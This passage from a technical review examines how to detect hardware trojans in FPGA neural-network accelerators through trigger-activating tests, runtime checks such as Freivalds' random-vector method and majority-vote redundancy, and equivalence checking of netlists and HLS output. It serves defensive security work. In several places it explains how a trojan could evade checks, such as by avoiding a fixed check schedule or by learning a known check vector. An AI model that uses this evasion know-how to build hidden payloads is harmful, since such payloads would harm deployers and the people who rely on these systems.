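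The attacker is constrained too, because a counter that never fires in service is useless. A camera that sends 30 images a second for ten years sends about 9.5 billion images. At full speed, the CIFAR-10 accelerator can process that many in 55 days, and the digit network in under four hours. If an accelerator will be idle for most of its working life, the deployer can therefore run a lifetime of inferences before installing it and fire any counter that would have fired in service. The deployer loses this advantage if the accelerator runs at full speed in service, as it might in a data centre.

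Testing can also miss a trojan that triggers after a set number of clock ticks. At the 100 MHz that Ahmed and colleagues used, a 32-bit tick counter overflows in 43 seconds and a 48-bit one in 33 days, whatever the chip is doing. A tester can't speed up the clock much, so a trigger set for one year of ticks takes about a year to find. Reloading the bitstream regularly clears the flip-flops, so with a nightly reload, a counter held in them can never get past one day's worth of ticks.

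### Real images are not random bits

The table assumes that every pattern is equally likely, but neighbouring pixels in photographs and handwritten digits resemble each other. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are black in every image. If a trigger needs bright values in those corners, the standard test set will never activate it, however many times the set is run.

Dependence between bits can also help the tester. Trigger patterns that are common in natural images will fire early, as the shorter triggers of Hou and colleagues did, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid them.

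A sensible test therefore mixes real images with random noise, which can reach input patterns that no photograph contains. But uniform noise at the input does not produce uniform bits deep inside the network, because the layers in between turn most noise images into similar internal values. If the trigger depends on those internal signals, the test could miss it, since some internal patterns may appear for neither real images nor noise.

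### Aiming tests at rare internal states

Researchers who work on ordinary chips have tried to improve on random inputs by using knowledge of the circuit. They assume that an attacker will build a trigger from signals that rarely take a particular value. A tester who knows the circuit can find those signals by simulation and search for inputs that set them to their rare values.

*MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) is the standard early method. It simulates the circuit with 100,000 random inputs and marks each signal that takes one of its values less than 20% of the time. It then goes through the inputs, starting with those that set the most marked signals to their rare values, flipping one bit at a time and keeping each flip that brings more signals to their rare values. It aims for each marked signal to take its rare value at least 1,000 times over the whole test set.

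The method works well for moderately rare signals but badly for very rare ones. Suppose a trigger needs four independent signals to take their rare values together, and the tests bring one of them to its rare value N times. The expected number of times all four coincide is N × p2 × p3 × p4, where p2, p3 and p4 are the other three signals' chances of being at their rare values. With N = 1,000 and each chance at 20%, the trigger should fire about eight times. With each chance at 1%, the expected number is 0.001.

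Chakraborty and colleagues tested it with thousands of randomly generated trojans on standard benchmark circuits. Trigger coverage is the share of trojans that the tests activated, and trojan coverage is the share that also changed a visible output.

| Circuit | Signals | Trigger coverage (four-signal triggers) | Trojan coverage (four-signal triggers) | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 1,010 | 99.90% | 90.17% | 8 hours |
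| c3540 | 1,184 | 87.34% | 64.88% | 3 hours |
| c5315 | 2,485 | 99.06% | 78.83% | 22 hours |
| c7552 | 3,720 | 95.01% | 84.47% | 45 hours |
| s15850 | 3,004 | 79.75% | 68.35% | 11 hours |
| s35932 | 6,500 | 100% | 96.80% | 8 hours |

The run times are from the experiment with two-signal triggers on a 2 GHz workstation and include checking the sampled trojans. Across the study's eight circuits, the method achieved an average trojan coverage of 82.78% for four-signal triggers, compared with 72.30% for 100,000 plain random inputs, and used 85% fewer inputs. The difference between the two coverage columns is the share of trojans that fired but went undetected because the wrong value never reached an output.

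The method also activated trojans that use small counters, which advance only when a rare condition occurs. With 32-state counters, it activated an average of 92.57% of these trojans across three circuits, compared with 82.32% for random inputs. A 32-state counter needs only five bits, so it is much smaller than the 32-bit counters above.

A later paper, *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021), found that the method reached only 50.6% trigger coverage on c5315, compared with the 99.06% originally reported. Every rare signal in the circuit had taken its rare value at least 1,000 times. Lyu and Mishra say the method suits triggers with four signals that aren't very rare, so harder triggers probably account for much of the gap. Coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how rare the sampled triggers were.

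Lyu and Mishra's own method uses a graph in which each rare signal is a point, and a line joins two points if some input sets both signals to their rare values at once. The signals in any trigger that can fire must therefore all be joined to each other. The method looks for the largest groups of this kind and uses a solver to find one input that sets every signal in a group to its rare value. That single test covers every trigger made from signals in the group. They report an improvement of several orders of magnitude for extremely rare triggers.

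For circuits with registers, such as accelerators, this speed depends on a scan chain, a test feature that lets the tester load any value into any register. With one, a tester could set a trojan's counter to its last value and trigger the trojan on the next clock tick. FPGA designs don't normally include a scan chain, although a deployer with the source could add one or set registers directly in simulation. Without that access, the tester has to reach the rare state through the normal inputs.

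Jayasena and Mishra found in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events* that the time to build Lyu and Mishra's graph grew exponentially with the number of rare signals. They turned instead to the software that chip makers use to generate tests for manufacturing defects. For each rare signal, the software looks for an input that would reveal whether the signal is stuck at its common value. Any such input must drive the signal to its rare value. They also generate tests for rarely taken branches in the source code. They argue that a trigger already in the source should fire once the tests have activated every rare signal and branch at least once, because the trigger's output is one of those signals.

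Some methods use reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which inputs reach rare states. Pan and Mishra (2021) report trigger coverage 14.5% better than earlier methods on average, and test generation 6.45 times faster. *DETERRENT* (2022) reached about 96% coverage with 169 times fewer test patterns on average than the methods it was compared with, and its coverage held as triggers grew wider. Its largest test circuit was a MIPS processor. *AdaTest* (2022) also uses reinforcement learning. One of its criticisms of MERO is that bringing every rare signal to its rare value many times can be impractical.

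A neural network accelerator is harder to test than these circuits. The digit network above, which is tiny by current standards, has 13,743 LUTs and 20,012 flip-flops, and one LUT can do the work of several gates. Each test also takes longer, because a search method has to simulate the circuit until an input has worked its way through. Jayasena and Mishra needed 21 clock ticks per test for an encryption circuit, while the CIFAR-10 accelerator takes about 50,000 ticks between one image and the next. The weights also limit the values a signal can take, since a signal in the last layer can take a rare value only if some image produces it through all the earlier layers.

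These methods also need a netlist, so they can't be used in position D or on an encrypted core. They suit a deployer who trusts the source but suspects the tool. The deployer can generate tests from the trusted circuit and run them on the board, hoping that the attacker built the trigger from the same rare signals. If the trigger is a counter that advances on every inference, these methods add nothing to a long run of inferences.

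*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) presents a tool that picks rare signals in a large design, adds a trigger such as a timer or a three-step sequence, and rejects any trojan that alters the design's behaviour in test mode. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) warns that simulation, random testing and production tests may never activate a rare trigger.

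### What no output test can see

Some trojans would pass even an endless test because their payload never changes the accelerator's outputs. Examples are the networks trained to leak their results through power use and a hidden circuit that records memory traffic. Two of the trojans that Pilato and colleagues added to circuits slowed them down or wasted energy. A deployer might catch those by measuring speed and power use, but only if it knows what the clean design should achieve.

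Other trojans can't fire under the test conditions, like the DPU trojan before somebody loads its weight changes. A trigger that responds to temperature or supply voltage may not fire on a laboratory bench. A tester who varies only the images may also miss triggers that depend on something held fixed, such as a control register, a memory address or the choice of network.

A match on the board applies only to the exact bitstream file the deployer tested, and only while the chip loads that file. It doesn't cover later edits.

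## Can results be checked while the accelerator is in service?

A test before installation catches a trojan only if the tester happens to set off its trigger. In service, the attacker has to set off the trigger, because a trojan that never fires leaves every answer correct. A check that runs alongside the accelerator can therefore ignore the trigger and only has to detect a wrong answer. It catches a trojan with a 64-bit trigger as easily as one with an 8-bit trigger, and the same is true of the DPU trojan that somebody programs after delivery.

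The deployer still needs the golden model for comparison. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues) describes how a trusted processor can use a fast custom chip from an untrusted factory as an untrusted accelerator and check its outputs, possibly with some delay. A practical check has to take less computation than the original task, because a processor that could redo all the work at full speed would leave little need for the accelerator.

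### Recomputing a random sample

The simplest way to reduce the work of checking is to have the trusted processor run the quantised network on a random fraction f of the inputs and compare its outputs with the accelerator's. If the trojan fires and changes an output, this check misses it with probability 1 − f. If the trojan fires m times and changes an output each time, the check misses all m changes with probability (1 − f)^m and catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m.

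The table gives the number of times the trojan must fire for the deployer to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. It also shows the processor's workload when the two clean accelerators from the FINN-Tro experiment run at full speed.

| Share recomputed | Firings for a 95% chance | Inferences to redo per second, digit network | Inferences to redo per second, CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
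| 0.1% | 2,995 | 740 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,400 | 20 |
| 10% | 29 | 74,000 | 200 |
| 50% | 5 | 369,000 | 1,000 |

Sampling works well against trojans that fire often. At f = 1%, the processor would find a mismatch every 5,000 to 6,500 images on average, even with the weakest FINN-Tro configuration. That is about every three minutes of video at 30 images a second.

Recomputing a sample of the results works badly against a trojan that needs to succeed only once. If an attacker puts the trigger pattern on one stop sign and one car drives past, a 1% sample misses the event 99 times in 100. Detection is more likely if a whole fleet carries the same trojan, because m counts the firings in all the cars. A deployer whose inputs arrive slowly, for example at 30 images a second, may be able to recompute every answer on an ordinary processor, which makes f 100%.

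The accelerator must not be able to tell which inferences the processor will check. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language models that run on strangers' computers, draws its sample only after the operators have committed to their results. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends queries that look like ordinary use and reveals itself after the answers arrive. On an FPGA, the processor can do this more simply by keeping a copy of each input and picking the sample once the answers are back. Sending a fixed test image every hour would be much weaker, since a trojan could stay inactive for that image.

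A bit-exact FPGA design is easier to monitor than a GPU. According to *TAO* (2025), the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or even on repeated runs on one GPU, so a checker has to accept small differences. If an FPGA design is not bit-exact and has the 2% rate of ordinary mismatches seen in one hls4ml project, checking 1% of inferences (f = 1%) would produce a false alarm about every 5,000 inferences.

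### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 checks a product with far fewer operations than computing it takes. Suppose an untrusted device returns C as the product A × B. The checker draws a random vector s, computes Bs and then A(Bs), and compares the result with Cs. For n × n matrices, this takes 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ to compute the product by the ordinary method. When n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

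For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the device returns 51 instead of 50. With s = (3, 5), the checker gets A(Bs) = (167, 379) and Cs = (167, 384), and rejects the result because the two vectors differ.

The checker can test a claimed matrix product C = AB by drawing a random vector s and comparing Cs with A(Bs). A correct product always passes, so the check raises no false alarms. If C is wrong, C − AB has a nonzero entry in some row. Once the other entries of s are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this nonzero entry can make the row's product with s zero. If the checker draws each entry of s uniformly at random from a set S, the chance of a miss is at most 1/|S|, and k independent repetitions reduce it to at most 1/|S|^k. This bound requires exact arithmetic modulo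 a prime larger than any value in the layer. Floating-point versions exist, but *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) has to allow an error margin calibrated on honest runs, and a trojan that changes results only slightly could stay within such a margin.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied the method to neural networks. A trusted, protected area inside an Intel processor checked multiplications done by an untrusted GPU. With two repetitions per layer and about a million possible values for each entry of s, the GPU had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result past the check in a 50-layer network. Unlike sampling, this protects every inference, including the one with the stop sign.

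Without batching, the basic method saves no computation for a fully connected layer. The layer multiplies one input vector x by the weight matrix W to get y, and computing Ws takes as many multiplications as computing y. But the weights don't change in service, so Tramèr and Boneh compute Ws once and store it. Each check compares y·s with x·(Ws), which takes one multiplication per input and one per output. For the three layers of the digit network, this reduces the number of multiplications from 268,800 to 1,818.

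The vector has to stay secret. An attacker who knew that s was (3, 5) could add 5 to the first output and subtract 3 from the second, and the check would pass. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) avoids this by fixing the claimed result before drawing the vector. Tramèr and Boneh instead reuse a secret vector, and show that using it n times raises the chance of missing an error by at most a factor of n.

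Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maverick* that a reused secret leaks a little with every query. They draw fresh randomness for each check and look at only a few positions. Checking t of m outputs directly would catch a single wrong output with probability t/m, so they first apply an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many positions. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work took 7.27 milliseconds instead of 135.12, including the time needed to hide the input from the server. Fresh randomness matters less if the deployer takes the accelerator out of service at the first mismatch, because a trojan that guesses wrong gets no second attempt.

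#### Nonlinear layers and the last layer

Freivalds' check covers only the linear steps. The trusted processor must compute the rest, including activation functions and pooling, which made up about 1.5% of the computation for VGG-16 in Tramèr and Boneh's work. The accelerator doesn't have to wait for these steps. In one mode of the system by Merbaum and colleagues, the server runs the whole network and sends back every matrix product, and the client then replays the nonlinear steps and checks the products. Each replayed result is the input that the next layer should have used, so the check also catches errors introduced between layers.

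The processor must also choose the final class, because a checker that verified the last multiplication but accepted the accelerator's label would miss the payload by Ahmed and colleagues. That payload changes the scores after the last multiplication and before the label is chosen.

#### What it would take on an FPGA

The main obstacle is getting the intermediate results off the chip. Tramèr and Boneh report more than 50 megabytes of traffic per VGG-16 inference, or more than 1.5 gigabytes a second at 30 images a second. A FINN layer combines the multiplication and the activation in one block and streams the result to the next layer, so the raw sums never leave the block. A FINN user could change the design to output them, but the buyer of an encrypted core could not.

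The savings also depend on the network. Tramèr and Boneh measured a 20-fold speedup for VGG-16 over running everything in the protected area, but the network did not fit in that area's memory, which greatly slowed the comparison run. For MobileNet, a network designed to need little computation, the speedup was 3.6- to 6.4-fold. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that on small matrices, a simple implementation of the check with ten repetitions took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication it was checking. With batching, the overhead fell below 1% only for matrices with at least 16,384 rows.

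One-bit networks probably benefit least from this check. An ordinary processor can handle 64 one-bit weights in a single operation, so if the inputs are also single bits, it can redo the digit network's multiplications in about 4,200 such operations. The check replaces these with 1,818 multiplications of much larger numbers, which saves little. It makes more sense for large networks with 8-bit weights.

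Cryptographic proofs can cover more of an inference, but they are far too slow for a camera. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that takes 58.8 seconds on a data-centre GPU to prove that a large language model computed a single token correctly, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof.

### Redundant and self-checking hardware

A deployer without a spare processor can put the check inside the accelerator. The most direct study of this is *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, by Sun, Halak and Kazmierski at the University of Southampton. They built accelerators for three compact image networks (MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet) that recognize German traffic signs, and put a trojan in one processing unit at a time to see where it did the most harm.

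| Unit with the active trojan | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 9% |
| Convolution, batch normalisation or fully connected layer | 4% to 14% |
| Max pooling, units that handle the centre of the image | 16% to 35% |
| Activation (ReLU6) | 68% to 91% |
| Final classification | 100% |

They then protected only the vulnerable units, in two ways. Selective hardware redundancy builds three copies of each unit and takes a majority vote, so a single bad copy never affects the output. The second design uses less hardware, adding two trusted units and a spare for each type of unit. At every clock tick, a controller gives the trusted pair the same input as one working unit, compares the results, and moves on to the next. If a unit disagrees with the vote, the spare replaces it.

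| | Triplicated units | Rotating check |
|---|---|---|
| Extra logic | 6% to 10% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Images misclassified under attack | 9% to 14% | 5% to 14% |
| Time to correct a fault | Immediate | Up to 148 clock ticks |

The unprotected designs got every image wrong under attack. For the protected ones, the researchers assumed that the attacker would move the trojan to the pooling units that handle the edges of the image. In synthesis for an Intel FPGA, the rotating check added 128 logic modules to every design. The paper reports that protecting every unit by majority vote increases size by 99%. That is about the size of one extra copy, but triplication needs two, so the actual increase is probably closer to 200%.

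The ranking of vulnerable units depends heavily on the trojans the researchers chose. Their trojan in the convolution layers only switched a multiplier to a less precise mode, which a network tolerates well. Neither design protects the connections between multiply-add units, where Hou and colleagues' trojan did far more damage.

The rotating check can also miss corrupted operations because it only samples them. In the ShuffleNet design it cycles through 144 activation units, so a payload that corrupts a single operation has about a 1 in 144 chance of coinciding with the check. The order is also fixed, so a trojan could be timed to avoid it.

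More seriously for a deployer, Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can make only one small change, late in the process, and who is not a supplier of circuit blocks. A compromised compiler would insert the same trojan into all three copies, so their outputs would agree and the vote would not detect it.

Checksums add less overhead than copies. *Efficient Error Detection for Matrix Multiplication with Systolic Arrays on FPGAs* (Libano, Rech and Brunhaver, 2021) describes a check that adds up each column of A and each row of B, multiplies the matching totals, and adds the products. The result must equal the sum of all the entries of C. In the example above, the totals are (4, 6) and (11, 15), which give 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, and the correct entries also add up to 134 (19 + 22 + 43 + 50). The check adds between 0.35% and 0.81% to the arithmetic in the convolution layers of three standard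 networks. When the researchers injected more than 623,000 faults into an FPGA design, the check detected 97.4% of them. In a small test array, the probability of a false alarm was 2.39%.

The checksum is meant to catch radiation damage, which isn't designed to evade detection. It is in effect Freivalds' check with a publicly known vector of ones, so a payload that swaps two numbers in the product matrix C leaves the total unchanged. A secret random vector would fix that, but it would require more multipliers, and the secret would have to come from outside the suspect circuit.

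Other monitors check only the network's final outputs. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Runtime Detection of Soft-Error Anomalies in DPU-Accelerated Neural Networks*, calibrate such a monitor by injecting faults into a DPU, and combine its results over a window of inferences to reduce false alarms. This monitor could catch a trojan that keeps corrupting the outputs, but would probably miss one that occasionally gives a confident, ordinary-looking wrong answer.

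### Leaks, shared tools and late alarms

None of these methods detects a trojan that leaks information while the answers stay correct, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge for their own designs. Power measurements might help. In a thesis on side channels in FPGA accelerators, Meyers (2026) argues that the data-dependent power use that exposes secrets can also be used to monitor the circuit. But a trojan as small as the spiking-network one would barely show up in these measurements.

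A checker built into the FPGA usually comes from the same suspect tools as the accelerator, so a compromised version of Vivado could disable the comparison as easily as it could add the trojan. Two accelerators from different suppliers could check each other, but Wahby and colleagues note that this gives no assurance if the suppliers collude. Two designs for AMD chips would normally both pass through Vivado, so the second accelerator would need another vendor's chip and tools, and a matching quantised network.

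Checking results on a separate processor is safer if the accelerator can't tamper with it. Wahby and colleagues require that the untrusted chip influence the checker only through a defined interface, and suggest that this might require separate power supplies. The ARM cores on a Zynq chip don't meet that standard by default because they share external memory with the FPGA. A trojan with access to that memory could read the secret vector or overwrite the saved input before the processor recomputes the answer.

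Finally, the alarm may come too late. A deployer who analyses medical scans overnight can hold back each result until the check has passed. A car can't wait long at a junction, so its designers must decide what it does if the alarm comes after it has acted on the result. Wahby and colleagues suggest a fail-safe such as a kill switch, but a car that shuts off its vision system while moving needs another way to stop safely. The system also has to save enough evidence for an investigation. Replaying the saved input will trigger a trojan that responds to the image again, but if the trojan is triggered by a counter, the investigator also needs to know how many inferences and clock ticks have passed since the last reset.

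## Can a proof of equivalence show that the design tools added nothing?

Testing and runtime checks rely on the accelerator's answers, so they can't find a trojan until it changes one. A deployer that has the accelerator's source can instead use equivalence checking, which takes two descriptions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist that Vivado produced from it, and tries to prove that they behave identically for every input. A successful proof rules out a trojan with a 64-bit trigger as firmly as one with an 8-bit trigger. When the circuits differ, the checker usually returns an input that exposes the difference.

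Designers of custom chips routinely use equivalence checking. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Your FPGA Synthesis Flow Requires Verification*, an article that promotes a commercial checker, credits the technique with bringing automatic synthesis into mainstream use. The article says FPGA teams use it much less, partly because many believe they can fix any bug by loading a new design.

### How the check works

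The checker first tries to pair each register in the golden design with one in the netlist. Between clock ticks, a circuit computes its outputs and new register values from its inputs and current register values, using logic that has no memory of its own. If every register has a partner, the checker can therefore cut both circuits at the registers and compare the logic in between piece by piece. If every piece matches and both circuits start in the same state, they will always produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

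*Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual comparison. The checker joins the two pieces into one circuit, called a miter, that feeds both the same inputs. An XOR gate compares each pair of outputs and outputs 1 if they differ. An OR gate combines the results, so the miter outputs 1 exactly when the pieces disagree. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1. If it proves that none exists, the pieces are equivalent.

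For example, the source might describe a 32-bit register that copies its input at every clock tick, while the suspect netlist does the same but flips the lowest bit when the input equals one particular value, K. The miter then outputs 1 only if all 32 input bits match K. This condition is one large AND, so the value of every bit is forced. The solver sets the first bit to match K, then the second, and finds K after 32 steps. Random testing would need nearly five hours on the digit-reading accelerator for a good chance of hitting K. With a 64-bit trigger, the solver would take 64 steps, while random testing would have almost no chance of finding it.

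Triggering a trojan with a counter protects it no better. The checker cuts the circuits at the registers, so the solver can assign them any values, including the counter's final value. The counter's registers also have no match in the golden design, which is itself a warning sign.

The same freedom causes false alarms. *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* gives an example with a four-bit register B, which the circuit always loads with exactly one bit set. The source copies B to the output if exactly one bit is set and outputs 1111 otherwise, while the synthesised version just copies B. The two versions always agree in practice, but a checker that looks only at the logic after the register can pick B = 1011, a value that never occurs, and report a mismatch. To prevent this, a model checker, which explores the states a circuit can reach, can prove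 separately that B always has exactly one bit set. The equivalence checker can then assume this.

### When the registers don't match

FPGA tools often change a design's registers. A common optimisation, retiming, moves logic from one side of a register to the other to allow a faster clock. Suppose the golden design adds a, b and c in one clock tick and stores the total. After retiming, the circuit might store a + b in one register and c in another, and add them after the tick. The output is the same at every tick, but no register in the golden design holds a + b, so the checker has nothing to compare the new register with.

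This problem can occur even in trivial designs. Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders of Brigham Young University built a 32-bit counter whose top bit made a light blink. After the FPGA tools removed one flip-flop, Cadence Conformal, a checker made for custom chips, could no longer match the design with its source.

The tools can make many such changes to an accelerator. Retiming can rebalance its many pipeline stages. If the source describes the weights as an array, the tool may put them into block RAM. The tool may also move a multiplication, and the registers around it, into a DSP block. To follow these changes, the checker needs a model of how each block RAM and DSP block behaves.

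Sequential equivalence checking handles such cases by comparing behaviour over several clock cycles instead of one. It takes more computing time, so Semiconductor Engineering recommends matching registers wherever possible and using sequential checking only on the remaining parts of the design.

### Multiplication

Multipliers are known to be hard for SAT solvers. Their adders contain long chains of XOR gates, and a solver can deduce little from an XOR until nearly all of its inputs have values, whereas a single 0 input fixes the output of an AND. Solvers also depend on finding internal signals that are the same in the two circuits being compared, and synthesis tends to remove these signals.

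A general approach can do very badly at checking whether circuits are equivalent. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes a set of problems about whether two multiplier circuits, commonly 16-bit ones, ever give different outputs for the same input. Its baseline solved none of the four problems set aside for validation.

Part of the difficulty comes from resolution, the method standard SAT solvers use to build proofs by repeatedly combining two logical conditions into a new one. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) concerns a limit of this method, not of the problem itself, so a solver that uses a different method may not have it.

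Zhu and colleagues kept the SAT solver but changed the problem they gave it. Their method converts both circuits into small LUTs while preserving matching signals, and treats the XOR gates as linear equations, which it simplifies by elimination. On 20 circuits built from 32 × 32-bit multipliers, it solved every case within 2,000 seconds. Without the XOR step, the same solver finished seven cases in that time and 19 within an hour.

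Algebra works even better on multipliers. In *Avoiding Big Integers*, Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026) turn each gate into a polynomial and check whether the polynomials imply the formula for multiplication. For example, a half adder adds two bits x and y. Its carry is c = xy and its sum bit is s = x + y − 2xy, and the specification requires 2c + s − x − y = 0. Substituting the gates gives 2xy + x + y − 2xy − x − y, which is zero, so the circuit is correct. If somebody replaced the XOR gate with an OR gate, the sum bit would be x + y − xy and the remainder would be xy. This is nonzero only when both bits are 1, which is the input that exposes the fault.

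For a 64-bit multiplier, the numbers in these polynomials reach 2^127, which makes the arithmetic slow. Hofstadler and colleagues therefore do the calculation several times in parallel, each time modulo a different small prime, and use a SAT solver to prove some intermediate steps. Their tool, TalisMan2.0, verified all 207 multipliers in their test set, each within the 300-second limit. Most were 64 bits wide and the widest were 128 bits. None of the five other tools they tried verified the whole set. All 207 circuits were correct, so the experiment does not show how long the tool would take on a multiplier with a trojan.

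Checking times still vary a lot with the design of the multiplier. *ReVEAL* (2025) reports 0.69 seconds for one 128-bit design and 4,948 seconds for another, both optimised by a synthesis tool.

Most FPGA accelerators use far smaller widths than these. Two 8-bit numbers have only 65,536 possible combinations, so a checker could try them all. Adding hundreds of products is probably harder to check, especially when the tool has rearranged the adders and left few registers between them. Multiplications in DSP blocks may be easier to check than those in LUTs. If the checker recognises that the DSP block performs the source's multiplication, it only has to compare the inputs and what happens to the result.

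### Experiments on FPGA designs

*Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, by Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021), reports the most thorough public test of equivalence checking against a compromised FPGA tool. They assume the source is clean and the attack comes from the tool or from someone who edits the bitstream. They also suggest that a separate party run the comparison, because an attacker who controls the deployer's computer might tamper with the checker too.

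They tried three ways of building a design so that it could be checked afterwards. In the physical comparison, a trusted supplier delivers a block that it has placed and routed, and a script checks that every LUT, location and wire is unchanged in the finished design. In the functional comparison, the supplier delivers a synthesised netlist, the user tells Vivado not to optimise it further, and Conformal checks that the logic still behaves the same. The bitstream-level comparison covers a whole design. It converts the finished bitstream back into a netlist and compares that with a netlist from Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool.

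| | Physical comparison | Functional comparison | Bitstream-level comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 53 blocks, up to 35,187 LUTs | The same 53 blocks | 17 whole designs, up to about 4,000 LUTs |
| Deliberate changes | 636, all detected | 106, all detected | 340, and all that affected behaviour detected |
| Extra logic | 4.7% more slices | 2.8% more slices | About 15% more LUTs |
| What the deployer must trust | Supplier's block, and Vivado's report of the finished design | Supplier's netlist, and Vivado's report of the finished design | Yosys and the bitstream converter |

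A slice is a small group of LUTs and flip-flops. The changes included altered LUT contents, swapped wires and internal signals connected to a new output port. They were random edits, not complete trojans, but this matters less for a proof than for a test, because a proof doesn't depend on how rarely a difference appears.

None of the three methods worked at first. Vivado swapped the inputs of LUTs at the edges of the supposedly fixed blocks, which made most of the physical comparisons fail until the researchers locked the pins. Conformal almost always rejected a netlist with the RTL as the reference. With Lattice's standard tools, only 12% of the bitstreams matched their RTL. The researchers then put the source through Yosys first, which left Lattice's tools with little to optimise, and replaced Conformal with OneSpin 360 EC-FPGA, a checker built for FPGAs. With these changes, the bitstream-level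 comparison succeeded on all 17 designs.

This solution moves the deployer's trust from Lattice to Yosys. Cahill and colleagues admit that open-source code isn't automatically safe, but anyone with the time and skill can inspect it.

Checks on clean designs took between 3.2 and 308 seconds. Checks on altered designs took much longer, averaging up to about five hours per design, and a few were still running after more than a week. The researchers suspect that the checker was trying every possible pairing of the registers before giving up. A deployer therefore has to treat an unfinished check as a failure, not a probable pass. Since clean designs finished within minutes, a check that runs for a day is already suspicious, at least for designs of this size.

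None of the designs was a neural network accelerator. The nearest was probably a JPEG encoder with 35,187 LUTs and 240 DSP blocks, which passed the functional comparison. It has more than twice as many LUTs as the digit-reading accelerator, so size alone doesn't rule out checking a small accelerator this way. But the JPEG comparison was easier because the netlist kept its original signal names and Vivado was instructed not to change the block. A netlist recovered from a bitstream has lost its internal names, so the checker has to match up the registers without them.

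### What the commercial tool covers

Siemens now sells the successor to OneSpin's checker as Questa Equivalent FPGA, and the details here come from the vendor. According to *Questa Equivalent FPGA*, the tool handles inferred memories, DSP optimisations, pipelining, retiming and re-encoded state machines, which covers the main obstacles in an accelerator. The slides in Siemens' *Leveraging FPGA Optimized EC* (2025) add duplicated and merged registers to the list. They describe a check in two steps, from RTL to the synthesised netlist and from there to the placed-and-routed netlist, which helps show where a difference arose. A product from Graf Research extends the check to the bitstream, where a malicious LUT would become active.

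Siemens promises "absolute assurance", but the slides give no run times or design sizes. On one slide, a chief engineer at Hitachi calls OneSpin's checkers "indispensable" for certifying a safety controller. In Verification Academy's *Questa Equivalent FPGA*, engineers at Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, praise the tool's support for vendors' memory and DSP blocks. Both endorsements appear in material from Siemens, which runs Verification Academy as a training site.

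According to the slides, the tool also detects a trojan that leaks an encryption key through power consumption. This is a surprising claim for an equivalence checker, since such a trojan can leave every output correct. Presumably the tool reports that the trojan's registers have no counterparts in the source. A deployer worried about leaks should therefore read the list of unmatched registers even when all the outputs agree. Experiments by Cahill and colleagues showed that a leak through a new output port is easier to find.

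Siemens advertises direct links to the design software of AMD, Altera and Microchip, which help the checker match the two designs. An article in Semiconductor Engineering argues that a checker must not depend on hints from the synthesis tool. If a deployer suspects Vivado, a hint from it about which registers correspond is still fairly harmless, because a wrong pairing makes the proof fail. An instruction to ignore an output, or to assume that a signal never changes, is dangerous because the proof then skips whatever depends on it. Cahill and colleagues had to tell Conformal to ignore some unused outputs, so a deployer can't avoid such instructions entirely and should review each one.

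### From C++ to RTL

All of these comparisons start from RTL or a netlist. In an accelerator built with FINN or hls4ml, a high-level synthesis tool writes most of the RTL, so a trojan that this tool adds is already in the reference. To catch it, the deployer has to compare the RTL with the C++ source. This is difficult because C++ has no clock, and the tool assigns operations to clock cycles and variables to registers.

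Abderehman's PhD thesis, *Reverse Engineering of High-Level Synthesis and its Applications* (2022), presents BLAST, a checker for this step. BLAST relies on the regular structure of RTL from HLS tools, in which a controller steps through a series of states and a datapath does the arithmetic. For each state, it traces the signals back from each register to find the operation that sets the register's value, such as r = a × b. This produces a C-like description of the RTL.

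BLAST then compares this description with the original C, using the method from Abderehman, Karfa and Reddy's *DEEQ*. The method lists the possible paths through both programs, uses data to match them, and uses a solver that supports arithmetic to prove that each matched pair computes the same results.

Abderehman tested BLAST on the three trojans that Pilato and colleagues had added through a compromised HLS compiler, and it detected all of them. Comparing the circuit with the C code exposed the trojan that slowed the circuit down and the one that weakened cryptographic cores. The third trojan wastes energy by making idle arithmetic units do work whose results are discarded, so it never changes the circuit's answers. BLAST finds it by searching for a specific pattern, a register that keeps inverting its own value and feeds a unit whose output nothing uses. BLAST would probably miss an energy-wasting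 trojan with a different pattern.

Abderehman says the underlying method can prove equivalence for small to medium designs from a commercial HLS tool. Even the small digit network may be too large for it, because one complete path through that network contains 268,800 multiplications by weights, and the solver would have to handle the resulting formula. Checking one layer at a time would make the formulas smaller, but the deployer would also have to check the connections between layers.

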